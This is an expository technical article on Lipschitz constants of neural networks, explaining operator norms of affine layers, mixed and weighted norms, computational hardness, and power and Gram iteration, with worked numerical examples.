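# Lipschitz constants of neural-network layers: operator norms, componentwise activations and their composition

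## What a Lipschitz constant says about a network

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 5, moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most five times that distance, wherever the input starts and whichever direction it moves. The concept is named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz and was long used mainly in analysis and the theory of differential equations. Researchers began applying it to neural networks because a small, well-chosen change to an image can make a classifier give a different answer. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, treat the constant as one measure of this sensitivity. A survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also covers its use in studying how well networks perform on data from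 outside the training set and how their sensitivity changes during training.

### Measuring a change

"Distance" needs a definition first. A norm is a rule that assigns a length ‖x‖ to every vector x. Only the zero vector may have length zero, multiplying a vector by a number must multiply its length by the absolute value of that number, and the length of a sum must not exceed the sum of the lengths. Many rules qualify. Most work on networks uses one of these, for a vector with coordinates x₁, …, xₙ:

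- ℓ1: ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|
- ℓ2: ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length
- ℓ∞: ‖x‖∞ = the largest of |x₁|, …, |xₙ|

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can give very different lengths for the same change. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1 in all three norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of length 100 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore permits many small changes at once, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm permits large changes in only a few coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the same for both edits.

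A weighted norm multiplies each coordinate by its own positive weight before taking an ordinary norm, so ‖x‖ becomes ‖(w₁x₁, …, wₙxₙ)‖. This is useful when the coordinates have different units, or when an error in one matters more than an error in another. The weights can also differ between layers of a network. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) gives each layer its own weighted ℓ1 norm, w₁|x₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ|, with the largest weight fixed at 1.

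Control theorists often use a more general norm than the weighted ℓ2 norm. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) uses √(xᵀPx), where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x. If P is diagonal, this is a weighted ℓ2 norm whose weights are the square roots of the diagonal entries. A non-diagonal P also mixes the coordinates, and some rules for activations that hold for weighted norms then fail.

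### Two small networks

A feedforward network alternates two kinds of map. An affine map multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. An activation φ is a fixed nonlinear function, which in most networks acts on each coordinate separately. With L affine maps, the whole network is

f(x) = W_L φ( … φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b_L.

The most common activation is ReLU (rectified linear unit), φ(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Scaman and Virmaux end the network with an affine map, as above, whereas Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, also apply an activation after the last affine map.

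Two networks small enough to work out by hand will serve as test cases. Both use ReLU and have no biases.

**Network A** has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with W₁ = diag(3, 1) and W₂ = [1, 3]. It computes f(x) = max(0, 3x₁) + 3 max(0, x₂).

**Network B** has one input, two hidden units and one output, with W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = [1, 1]. It computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|.

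### The constant, global and local

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Equivalently, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct points. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and is a Lipschitz bound. Papers use the term "Lipschitz constant" loosely. Combettes and Pesquet, for instance, call any number that satisfies the inequality "a Lipschitz constant", so a reader has to check whether a paper's "constant" is the smallest such number or just a valid bound.

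The constant depends on the norms used for the input and the output, which need not be the same. Luo and colleagues write K with the subscript p→q for a bound with inputs measured in ℓp and outputs in ℓq. They note that mathematicians do not normally use this notation, but that it suits work on robustness. The constant can also be absorbed into the norms. *LipSSM* (2026), which deals with chains of state-space models (a kind of sequence model), states its inequality with a matrix-weighted norm on each side and no L. Weighting the input by ρ² times the identity and leaving the output unweighted gives the ordinary statement with bound ρ.

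The global constant applies to all pairs of inputs, while a local constant applies only to pairs inside a stated region. A local constant therefore cannot exceed the global one, and it may exist even when there is no global constant. The function x² has no global constant because it gets steeper without limit, but its local constant between −r and r is 2r. A ReLU network has a finite global constant because it consists of finitely many affine pieces.

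How much a region matters varies. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computed exact constants for a small network that predicts wine quality from 11 inputs, through two hidden layers of 24 units with an activation that sorts values in pairs. Globally the ℓ2 constant was 4.23. With every input confined to the range from −0.1 to 0.1 it was 3.32; at ±0.2 it was 3.61, at ±0.4 it was 4.12, and by ±1 it had reached the global value. (Splittgerber also warns of a trap in the vocabulary. A "locally Lipschitz" function is one with a finite constant in some neighbourhood of each point, as x² has, which is a yes-or-no property and not a number for a region.)

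### Reading the constant off the derivative

Checking every pair of points is impossible, so for a smooth function of one variable we look for the steepest slope instead. For a network with several inputs and outputs, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives at x. Its steepness is measured by its operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. On an open convex region, one containing the whole straight segment between any two of its points, the network's Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over the points where the Jacobian exists.

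The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest norm among the Jacobians of its affine pieces. The ReLUs divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network is affine, with a constant Jacobian. If a piece with Jacobian Jᵢ contains a fraction tᵢ of the line segment from x to y, the output changes there by tᵢJᵢ(y − x), whose norm is at most tᵢ‖Jᵢ‖‖y − x‖. The fractions add up to 1, so the total change is at most the largest ‖Jᵢ‖ times ‖y − x‖. (If the segment runs along a boundary between pieces, the same bound holds for segments shifted slightly off the boundary, and so for the original segment by continuity.) A short step inside the piece with the largest ‖Jᵢ‖, in the direction its Jacobian stretches most, attains the ratio ‖Jᵢ‖ exactly, so the constant cannot be smaller.

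Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved the result for Lipschitz functions in general and for any choice of norms. Their proof uses Rademacher's theorem, that a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. At a crease they use Clarke's generalised Jacobian, the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians found arbitrarily close by. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest norm among them, so including the creases doesn't increase the largest Jacobian norm. *LipBaB* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for ReLU networks.

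Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out that Jordan and Dimakis left convexity out of their statement, although their proof uses it. Without convexity, the derivative can underestimate the local Lipschitz constant. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If the region consists of everything below 0 and everything above 1, the derivative is zero throughout it, because the function rises only in the gap. Yet a point just below 0 and a point just above 1 have outputs that differ by 1 at a distance of barely more than 1, so the local constant is 1. *Classification of Lipschitz derivatives in terms of semicontinuity* (2025) proves that a function on a convex set is γ-Lipschitz exactly when a pointwise measure of its steepness is at most γ everywhere,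 so on such sets the derivative isn't needed.

Network A has four pieces, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂. With a single output, the Jacobian is a row, the gradient, and its ℓ2 operator norm is its Euclidean length.

| Piece | Gradient | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (3, 3) | 3√2 ≈ 4.243 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

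The ℓ2 constant of Network A is therefore 3√2 ≈ 4.243. No smaller constant is valid, because the output rises from 0 to 6 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are √2 apart. The same two points are 1 apart in ℓ∞, where the constant is 6, and 2 apart in ℓ1, where it is 3. On the half-plane where x₁ is negative, the local ℓ2 constant is 3.

Network B has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Networks that learn the absolute value from data have constants close to this. Splittgerber trained ReLU networks on samples of |x| from 20 random starting points, and their exact constants averaged 1.15.

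### Why large networks need bounds

The table for Network A has four rows because two ReLUs can be on or off in four combinations. A network with N of them has up to 2^N combinations. Some of these may never occur (in Network B the two hidden units are never on together), but finding out which ones do is part of the computation. A ReLU version of the wine network, with its 48 hidden units, has up to about 280 trillion combinations. Splittgerber's program avoids most of them by splitting the input space step by step and discarding any region that provably cannot contain the steepest piece. Even so, it had not finished on that network after 12 hours. Faster hardware would help only a little, since Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two affine layers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*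 (2022) therefore treats exact computation as feasible only for very small networks and aims for guaranteed upper bounds for the rest.

A simple way to estimate a network's Lipschitz constant is to compute the Jacobian at many random inputs and keep the largest norm. This takes little compute, but it can underestimate the constant and never overestimate it, because the constant is the supremum over all inputs and the sample covers only some of them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms, stating that unless the sample contains every possible input, the data support a lower confidence bound on the constant but no upper bound.

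The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. The function 1000 · [max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.001)] rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is flat everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1000. If a thousand points are drawn uniformly at random from between −1 and 1, there is about a 61% chance that none of them lands on the ramp, in which case the estimate is zero.

The gap is smaller in real networks, but still substantial. Jordan and Dimakis compared sampling with exact ℓ∞ computations on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. Over small regions around an input, the largest sampled gradient underestimated the constant by 42% on average. On small networks for synthetic data, it was 33% too low. They also tested CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme-value statistics. Its estimate was 37% below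 the true constant in the handwriting test and 28% above it in the synthetic one, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Sampling never overestimates the Lipschitz constant, with one technical exception. The formula 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this formula at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights with zero volume among all possible weights.

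Sampling is still useful for detecting a loose upper bound, since the true constant must lie between the sampled value and the bound. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of large language models with heavily compressed weights, brackets the constant this way and prefers the sampled value as a practical measure of smoothness. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a guarantee that no small change of the input will move the output far requires an upper bound, because it has to cover inputs that nobody sampled. The bound must also be reasonably tight, as Combettes and Pesquet stress. If the true constant is 4, a bound of 4,000 is valid, but the largest input change it can certify is a thousand times smaller than the true constant would allow.

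We can find an upper bound without enumerating pieces by considering each of the maps that the network applies in sequence, since each is far simpler than the whole network. For an activation such as ReLU, we can read the steepest slope from its graph. For an affine map, the bias cancels when we subtract the outputs at any two inputs x and y, leaving W(x − y), so the map's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W.

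## Affine layers and their operator norms

Whatever norms we choose for the inputs and outputs of an affine layer f(x) = Wx + b, its Lipschitz constant is exactly the operator norm

‖W‖ = the maximum of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v,

with the output norm in the numerator and the input norm in the denominator. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, proves this for ℓp norms, and the same argument works for any pair of norms.

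Because the bias cancels, f(x) − f(y) = W(x − y), so the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ depends only on the difference v = x − y. Every nonzero v occurs as such a difference (take x = v and y = 0), so the supremum over pairs of distinct inputs equals the supremum of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over nonzero v. Scaling v by a nonzero constant doesn't change this ratio, so we can restrict v to length 1. The vectors of length 1 form a closed and bounded set, and ‖Wv‖ varies continuously over it, so some unit vector v* attains the supremum. This supremum is the operator norm ‖W‖, so ‖W‖ is the smallest valid L.

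Any two inputs that differ by a multiple of v* attain the constant, wherever they lie. An affine layer therefore has the same local constant on every region that contains a ball, however small. Restricting the inputs can lower the constant of a ReLU network, but only because it limits which ReLUs are on.

### Formulas for the three common norms

The operator norm is defined as a maximum over infinitely many directions. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, we can compute it by hand when the input and output use the same norm. Our example throughout is the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

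**The ℓ1 operator norm of W is its largest absolute column sum.** Wx is the sum of the columns of W weighted by the coordinates of x. By the triangle inequality, ‖Wx‖₁ is at most Σⱼ |xⱼ| ‖column j‖₁, which is at most the largest absolute column sum times ‖x‖₁. The input with a 1 in the coordinate for that column and zeros elsewhere attains this bound. In the example, the columns have absolute sums 7 and 5, so the norm is 7, and the input (1, 0) attains it with output (3, 4).

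The **ℓ∞ operator norm** of W is its largest absolute row sum. Output coordinate i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, so its absolute value is at most Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| when every |xⱼ| ≤ 1. In the row with the largest absolute sum, choosing each xⱼ as +1 or −1 to match the sign of wᵢⱼ attains this bound. The rows of W have absolute sums 3 and 9, so the norm is 9. The input (1, 1) attains it, with output (3, 9).

**The ℓ2 operator norm of W, also called the spectral norm, is its largest singular value.** For any input x, ‖Wx‖₂² = xᵀWᵀWx. The matrix WᵀW is symmetric, with nonnegative eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1. If x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, then ‖Wx‖₂² = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … ≤ λ₁‖x‖₂², with equality at x = v₁. The norm is therefore √λ₁, which is by definition the largest singular value of W. In the example, WᵀW = [[25, 20], [20, 25]] has eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm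 is √45 ≈ 6.708, attained in the direction (1, 1).

The same formulas give the constants of the affine layers in Networks A and B:

| Layer | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: diag(3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, second: [1, 3] | 3 | √10 ≈ 3.162 | 4 |
| B, first: (1, −1)ᵀ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 1 |
| B, second: [1, 1] | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 2 |

Flipping the sign of a weight leaves the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms unchanged, because column sums and row sums use absolute values, but it can change the spectral norm. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) shows this with the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], which has perpendicular rows and a spectral norm of √2. Replacing the −1 with 1 makes the rows identical and raises the norm to 2.

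### Different norms for inputs and outputs

Some layers require different norms on the input and output. The notation ‖W‖_{p→q} denotes the operator norm of W with inputs in ℓp and outputs in ℓq.

A layer with a single output is the simplest case. Its matrix is one row wᵀ, and the output norm is just the absolute value. The operator norm is then the largest value of |wᵀx| over inputs of length 1, which mathematicians call the dual norm of w. For inputs in ℓp it equals the ℓp* norm of w, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself:

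- inputs in ℓ1: the largest |wⱼ|
- inputs in ℓ2: the Euclidean length of w
- inputs in ℓ∞: the sum of the |wⱼ|

This explains why Network A's Lipschitz constants are 3, 3√2 and 6 when inputs are measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The constants are, respectively, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of its largest gradient, (3, 3).

The same reasoning gives two families of mixed norms. With inputs in ℓ1, the column argument works for any output norm, so the 1→q norm is the largest ℓq length of a column. With outputs in ℓ∞, each row acts as a separate single-output layer and the largest of their norms is the norm of the whole layer, so the p→∞ norm is the largest ℓp* length of a row. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) contains short proofs of both formulas. *Estimating the matrix p→q norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023) also gives the input that attains the row formula for p greater than 1. If w is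 the row with the largest ℓp* length, coordinate j of this input has the sign of wⱼ and size |wⱼ| to the power p* − 1. For p = 2 the input is w itself, and for p = ∞ it is the signs of w's entries.

Each of the two formulas follows from the other by transposing W. The ℓq length of Wx is the largest value of yᵀWx over vectors y with ℓq* length 1, and yᵀWx equals xᵀWᵀy. Maximising over x with ℓp length 1 as well shows that W from ℓp to ℓq has the same operator norm as Wᵀ from ℓq* to ℓp*. In particular, the ℓ1 operator norm of a matrix is the ℓ∞ operator norm of its transpose, and transposing leaves the spectral norm unchanged.

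For the example matrix, all nine combinations are:

| Input norm | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ2 | √74 ≈ 8.602 | √45 ≈ 6.708 | √41 ≈ 6.403 |
| ℓ∞ | 12 | √90 ≈ 9.487 | 9 |

The numbers grow down each column because a given input change is shortest in the ℓ∞ norm, and they shrink along each row because a given output change is also shortest in that norm.

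Mixed norms suit the first and last layers of a language model. The first layer, the embedding table, receives a vector with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out one column. The last layer gives a score to every item in the vocabulary. *MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training these two layers, measures changes to the embedding weights by the 1→2 norm, the length of the longest column. For the last layer it uses the 2→∞ norm, the length of the longest row, because the largest change in any one score limits how far the model's predicted probabilities can move. By the transposition rule, both are the 2→∞ norm once each matrix is stored with one row per vocabulary item.

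### Which operator norms are easy to compute

The formulas so far cover inputs in ℓ1, outputs in ℓ∞, and ℓ2 on both sides. According to Guth and colleagues, these are the only cases anyone knows how to compute efficiently for every matrix. The remaining three of the table's nine entries, 2→1, ∞→1 and ∞→2 in the lower left, are NP-hard, so no algorithm computes them in polynomial time unless P = NP. Rohn proved this for ∞→1, and Steinberg proved it whenever the input exponent p is larger than the output exponent q.

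Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a short argument for inputs in ℓ∞. Since ‖Mx‖ is a convex function of x, its maximum over the cube |xⱼ| ≤ 1 occurs at one of the 2ⁿ corners, where every coordinate is +1 or −1. Any graph defines a matrix M with one row per edge, which has +1 at one endpoint, −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. A corner x splits the vertices into two groups. An edge within a group contributes 0 to Mx, and an edge between the groups contributes 2 or −2. The ∞→1 norm of M is therefore twice the largest number of edges that any split can cut, and finding that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a triangle, the best split cuts two edges, so the norm is 4.

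Operator norms can be hard to compute even when the input and output norms are the same. Hendrickx and Olshevsky prove that computing the ℓp→ℓp norm to arbitrary precision is NP-hard for every rational p other than 1 and 2. This is a practical reason why researchers working on neural networks keep to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The hard entries in the table can still be approximated. A known method uses semidefinite programming (optimisation over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues) to approximate every norm with q ≤ 2 ≤ p to within a factor of π/2 ≈ 1.571. Matrices without negative entries are easier, though trained layers nearly always mix signs. Guth and colleagues note that the norm of a non-negative matrix can be computed exactly whenever p ≥ q, and *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) covers fast approximation in the same range. The example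 matrix has no negative entries, so the input (1, 1) attains all three of its ℓ∞ norms and there are no sign patterns to search.

Less is known when p is smaller than q. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, showed that even rough approximation is hard if p and q are both above 2 or both below it, assuming that NP problems have no randomised algorithms running in slightly more than polynomial time. Among the cases where p ≤ 2 ≤ q, the best studied is the 2→4 norm, which is NP-hard to compute almost exactly. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, approximate it to within a factor of the eighth root of the number of inputs, which is 2 for a layer with 256 inputs.

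These are worst-case results about how the difficulty grows, and the approximation error can be modest at realistic sizes. Guth and colleagues estimate a norm by trying a few well-chosen inputs, such as the rows of the matrix and its leading singular direction. For a million-by-million matrix, the true norm is at most 11.081 times their estimate for any p and q, and at most 3.985 times for 2→4. Multiplying the estimate by the corresponding factor gives an upper bound on the norm.

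### Weighted norms and their limit

If S is the diagonal matrix of weights, the weighted length of x is ‖Sx‖. Substituting z = Sx turns the ratio ‖SWx‖ / ‖Sx‖ into ‖SWS⁻¹z‖ / ‖z‖, so the weighted operator norm of W is the ordinary operator norm of SWS⁻¹.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, use weighted ℓ∞ norms in which a positive number ηᵢ divides coordinate i, so the weights are 1/ηᵢ and the length of x is the largest |xᵢ|/ηᵢ. The row-sum formula then becomes

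‖W‖ = max over i of Σⱼ (ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|wᵢⱼ|.

For the example matrix, η = (1, 1) gives the ordinary norm, 9. With η = (1, 4), the first row still gives 3 and the second gives 4/4 + 5 = 6, so the norm falls to 6. Setting η₂ = 4 divides the entry 4, which carries the first input into the second output, by 4. It also multiplies the opposite entry by 4, but that entry is 0. The diagonal entries 3 and 5 don't change for any η, because their factor is ηᵢ/ηᵢ = 1.

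A larger η₂ reduces the norm further. With η₁ = 1 the norm is 5 + 4/η₂, which approaches 5 but never reaches it. This limit is the spectral radius of |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. The spectral radius of a square matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which here are 3 and 5. No weighted ℓ∞ norm of W can be below the spectral radius of |W| if the same weights apply to inputs and outputs. The weighted formula uses only absolute values, so W and |W| have the same norm. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries, |W| has an eigenvector v with no negative entries whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius ρ. Then |W|v = ρv, so |W| multiplies the length of v by ρ in every norm. In the example v = (0, 1), which W maps to (0, 5).

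If all entries of v are positive, choosing η = v reaches the limit, because each weighted row sum Σⱼ vⱼ|wᵢⱼ|/vᵢ is then exactly ρ. For example, the matrix [[1, 4], [1, 1]] has an ordinary ℓ∞ norm of 5 and a spectral radius of 3, with eigenvector (2, 1). Taking η = (2, 1) makes both weighted row sums 3. If v contains zeros, as it does for W, we cannot divide by its entries, but we can still get as close to ρ as we like by adding a tiny positive number to every entry of |W|, which makes the eigenvector positive, and using that eigenvector as η. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) gives a different proof that ρ is the infimum for every matrix without negative entries, and *A Spectral Approach to Fixed Points in Product Spaces* (2026) notes that there may be no weights that attain it.

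*Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) applies this to implicit networks, whose hidden state x solves x = φ(Ax + Bu) for an input u. For activations such as ReLU, the solution is unique if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1. Because ReLU commutes with positive rescaling of each coordinate, we can then rescale the weights, without changing the predictions, until the ordinary row sums of |A| are below 1. Row sums are much easier to constrain during training. The paper states that the optimal scaling is positive whenever the leading eigenvalue is simple (not repeated). The matrix W is a counterexample, since its eigenvalue 5 is simple but the eigenvector (0, 1) has a zero entry. *Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form* (2017) gives the stronger condition that the claim needs, which is that no reordering of the coordinates makes the matrix block-triangular. The rescaling works even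 without this condition, because positive scaling factors can bring the norm close enough to the spectral radius that it is also below 1.

Weighted ℓ∞ norms of a matrix depend only on the absolute values of its entries. Pintore and Després's matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] has an unweighted spectral norm of √2, but the spectral radius of its absolute values is 2, so every weighted ℓ∞ norm is at least 2. *A Spectral Approach to Fixed Points in Product Spaces* explains that for matrices without negative entries, weighted ℓ2 norms give bounds as good as those from weighted ℓ∞ norms. For example, weighting the second coordinate twice as heavily as the first turns [[1, 4], [1, 1]] into [[1, 2], [2, 1]], whose spectral norm is 3.

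A lower weighted norm does not make the layer less sensitive in the original units. With η = (1, 4), a weighted length can be as little as a quarter of the ordinary ℓ∞ length, so the weighted bound of 6 gives a bound of only 24 in the ordinary norm, which is worse than the original 9. The weighted norm can give a better bound when W is applied repeatedly, because the factor of 4 enters only once. For four applications, the ordinary norm gives the bound 9⁴ = 6,561, and the weighted norm gives 4 × 6⁴ = 5,184. The actual ℓ∞ norm of W⁴ is 1,713. In a feedforward network, each layer can have its own norm weights, and the spectral-radius limit no longer applies to a layer by itself. A layer's norm weights then also have to suit the neighbouring layers, so choosing them is part of composing the layers.

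### Converting a bound from one norm to another

Often we have a bound in one norm and need it in another. For a vector with n coordinates,

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √n ‖x‖∞ and ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ ≤ √n ‖x‖₂.

If f has n inputs, m outputs and an ℓ2 bound L, then

‖f(x) − f(y)‖∞ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − y‖₂ ≤ √n L‖x − y‖∞,

so √n L is an ℓ∞ bound. The other conversions work in the same way, and they hold for whole networks as well as single layers:

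| Known bound | Factor for ℓ1 | Factor for ℓ2 | Factor for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | √n | n |
| ℓ2 | √m | 1 | √n |
| ℓ∞ | m | √m | 1 |

For large inputs, these factors can make a bound useless. For example, a layer that turns a 10,000-pixel picture into its negative replaces each brightness x by 1 − x. Its matrix is minus the identity, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1. Converting this norm to ℓ∞ gives a bound of 100, which would allow a change of 0.01 in every pixel to change some output by 1, the whole range from black to white. The row-sum formula gives the true ℓ∞ constant of 1.

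No smaller factor would be valid for every layer. A layer with a single output that adds up all 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by 0.01, also has an ℓ2 norm of 1. Its ℓ∞ norm is 100, and brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves the output by 1. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that a network can have a small ℓ2 constant and still be very sensitive to small changes spread over the whole input. The two layers have the same ℓ2 norm, so where ℓ∞ matters it is better to compute the ℓ∞ norm directly.

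Some norms include a factor that depends on dimension. The root-mean-square (RMS) length of a vector is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. With this norm on both sides, *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) finds that the operator norm of a layer with n inputs and m outputs is the spectral norm times √(n/m). A layer with 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs and a spectral norm of 1 has an RMS constant of 10, so a quoted constant is hard to interpret unless the norm is also given.

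The spectral norm is at most √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞), the geometric mean of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ operator norms. This conversion has no dimension factor, but it needs bounds on both norms. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves it by taking an eigenvector x of WᵀW for its largest eigenvalue, λ = ‖W‖₂². Since WᵀWx = λx, λ is at most ‖Wᵀ‖∞‖W‖∞, which equals ‖W‖₁‖W‖∞. For the example matrix, the bound is √63 ≈ 7.937 and the true value is 6.708. The inequality also extends to whole ReLU networks when applied to the Jacobian at each point. Network A has constants 3 in ℓ1 and 6 in ℓ∞, and their geometric mean, √18 = 3√2, equals its ℓ2 constant. For a large matrix, computing ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖∞ takes a single pass through the weights, whereas computing the spectral norm needs an iterative algorithm.

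## Computing the norm of dense and convolutional layers

A dense layer connects every input to every output, so its matrix W has no structure to exploit. The usual way to compute its spectral norm is power iteration, which starts from a vector u of length 1, often a random one, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute Wu. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
2. Multiply by the transpose to get WᵀWu.
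3. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new u.

For the earlier matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from u = (1, 0) gives Wu = (3, 4), so the first estimate of the norm is 5. Next, WᵀWu = (25, 20). Scaling this to length 1 and multiplying by W gives a vector of length 6.672, which is the second estimate. One more round gives 6.7078, and the true norm is √45 ≈ 6.7082.

To see why this works, we can write u = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Each round multiplies cᵢ by λᵢ before rescaling, so the component along v₁ outgrows the others. In the example, the eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the second component shrinks by a factor of nine relative to the first each round.

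Power iteration can underestimate the norm but never overestimate it, because each estimate is ‖Wu‖ for one unit vector u, and the norm is the maximum of ‖Wu‖ over all unit vectors.

Underestimating the norm can invalidate a certificate. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so, as the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns, stopping power iteration early inflates the radius. Using 5 instead of 6.708 makes the radius 34% too large. Small errors also compound across layers. If each of 50 norms is 1% too low, their product is about 40% too low.

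A certificate built on power iteration therefore needs an error margin, but we can't tell from the run how large the margin should be. If the iteration starts at u = (1, −1), an eigenvector for the eigenvalue 5, the estimate stays at √5 ≈ 2.236. If it starts at (1, −0.999), the estimate eventually climbs to 6.708, but in the first round it only moves from 2.2361 to 2.2362. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.01% would then return a third of the true norm. A random start is unlikely to be this bad, so a margin can hold with high probability, though not with certainty.

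### Bounds from above

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is a simple upper bound on the spectral norm. Its square equals the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. These are nonnegative, so their sum is at least the largest one, which is the square of the spectral norm. In the example, ‖W‖_F = √(45 + 5) ≈ 7.071. The bound can be very loose for large matrices. If a matrix has 1,000 equal singular values, its Frobenius norm is almost 32 times its spectral norm.

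Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, remove most of this excess by forming WᵀW and squaring it repeatedly before taking the Frobenius norm. WᵀW has eigenvalues 45 and 5, so its Frobenius norm is √(45² + 5²) ≈ 45.28, whose square root is 6.729. The square of WᵀW has eigenvalues 2,025 and 25 and a Frobenius norm of 2,025.15, whose fourth root is 6.7083. After another squaring, the bound exceeds the true norm by less than two parts in a billion.

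If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of W, these bounds are

(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p) for p = 2, 4, 8, …

Gram iteration bounds the norm σ₁ by (Σσᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where the σᵢ are the singular values. The sum is at least σ₁ᵖ, so the bound is never too small. If r singular values are nonzero, the sum is at most rσ₁ᵖ, so the bound is at most r^(1/p) times the true norm. For r = 1,000 and p = 2,048, that factor is 1.0034, and reaching this p takes ten matrix products. Unlike power iteration, Gram iteration has a known error limit for every matrix.

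The final step can use norms other than the Frobenius norm. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) prove in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* that any matrix norm gives a sequence that converges to σ₁, and that every term is an upper bound if the norm satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖. The largest absolute row sum is one such norm. For WᵀW it is 45, and √45 happens to equal the spectral norm of W.

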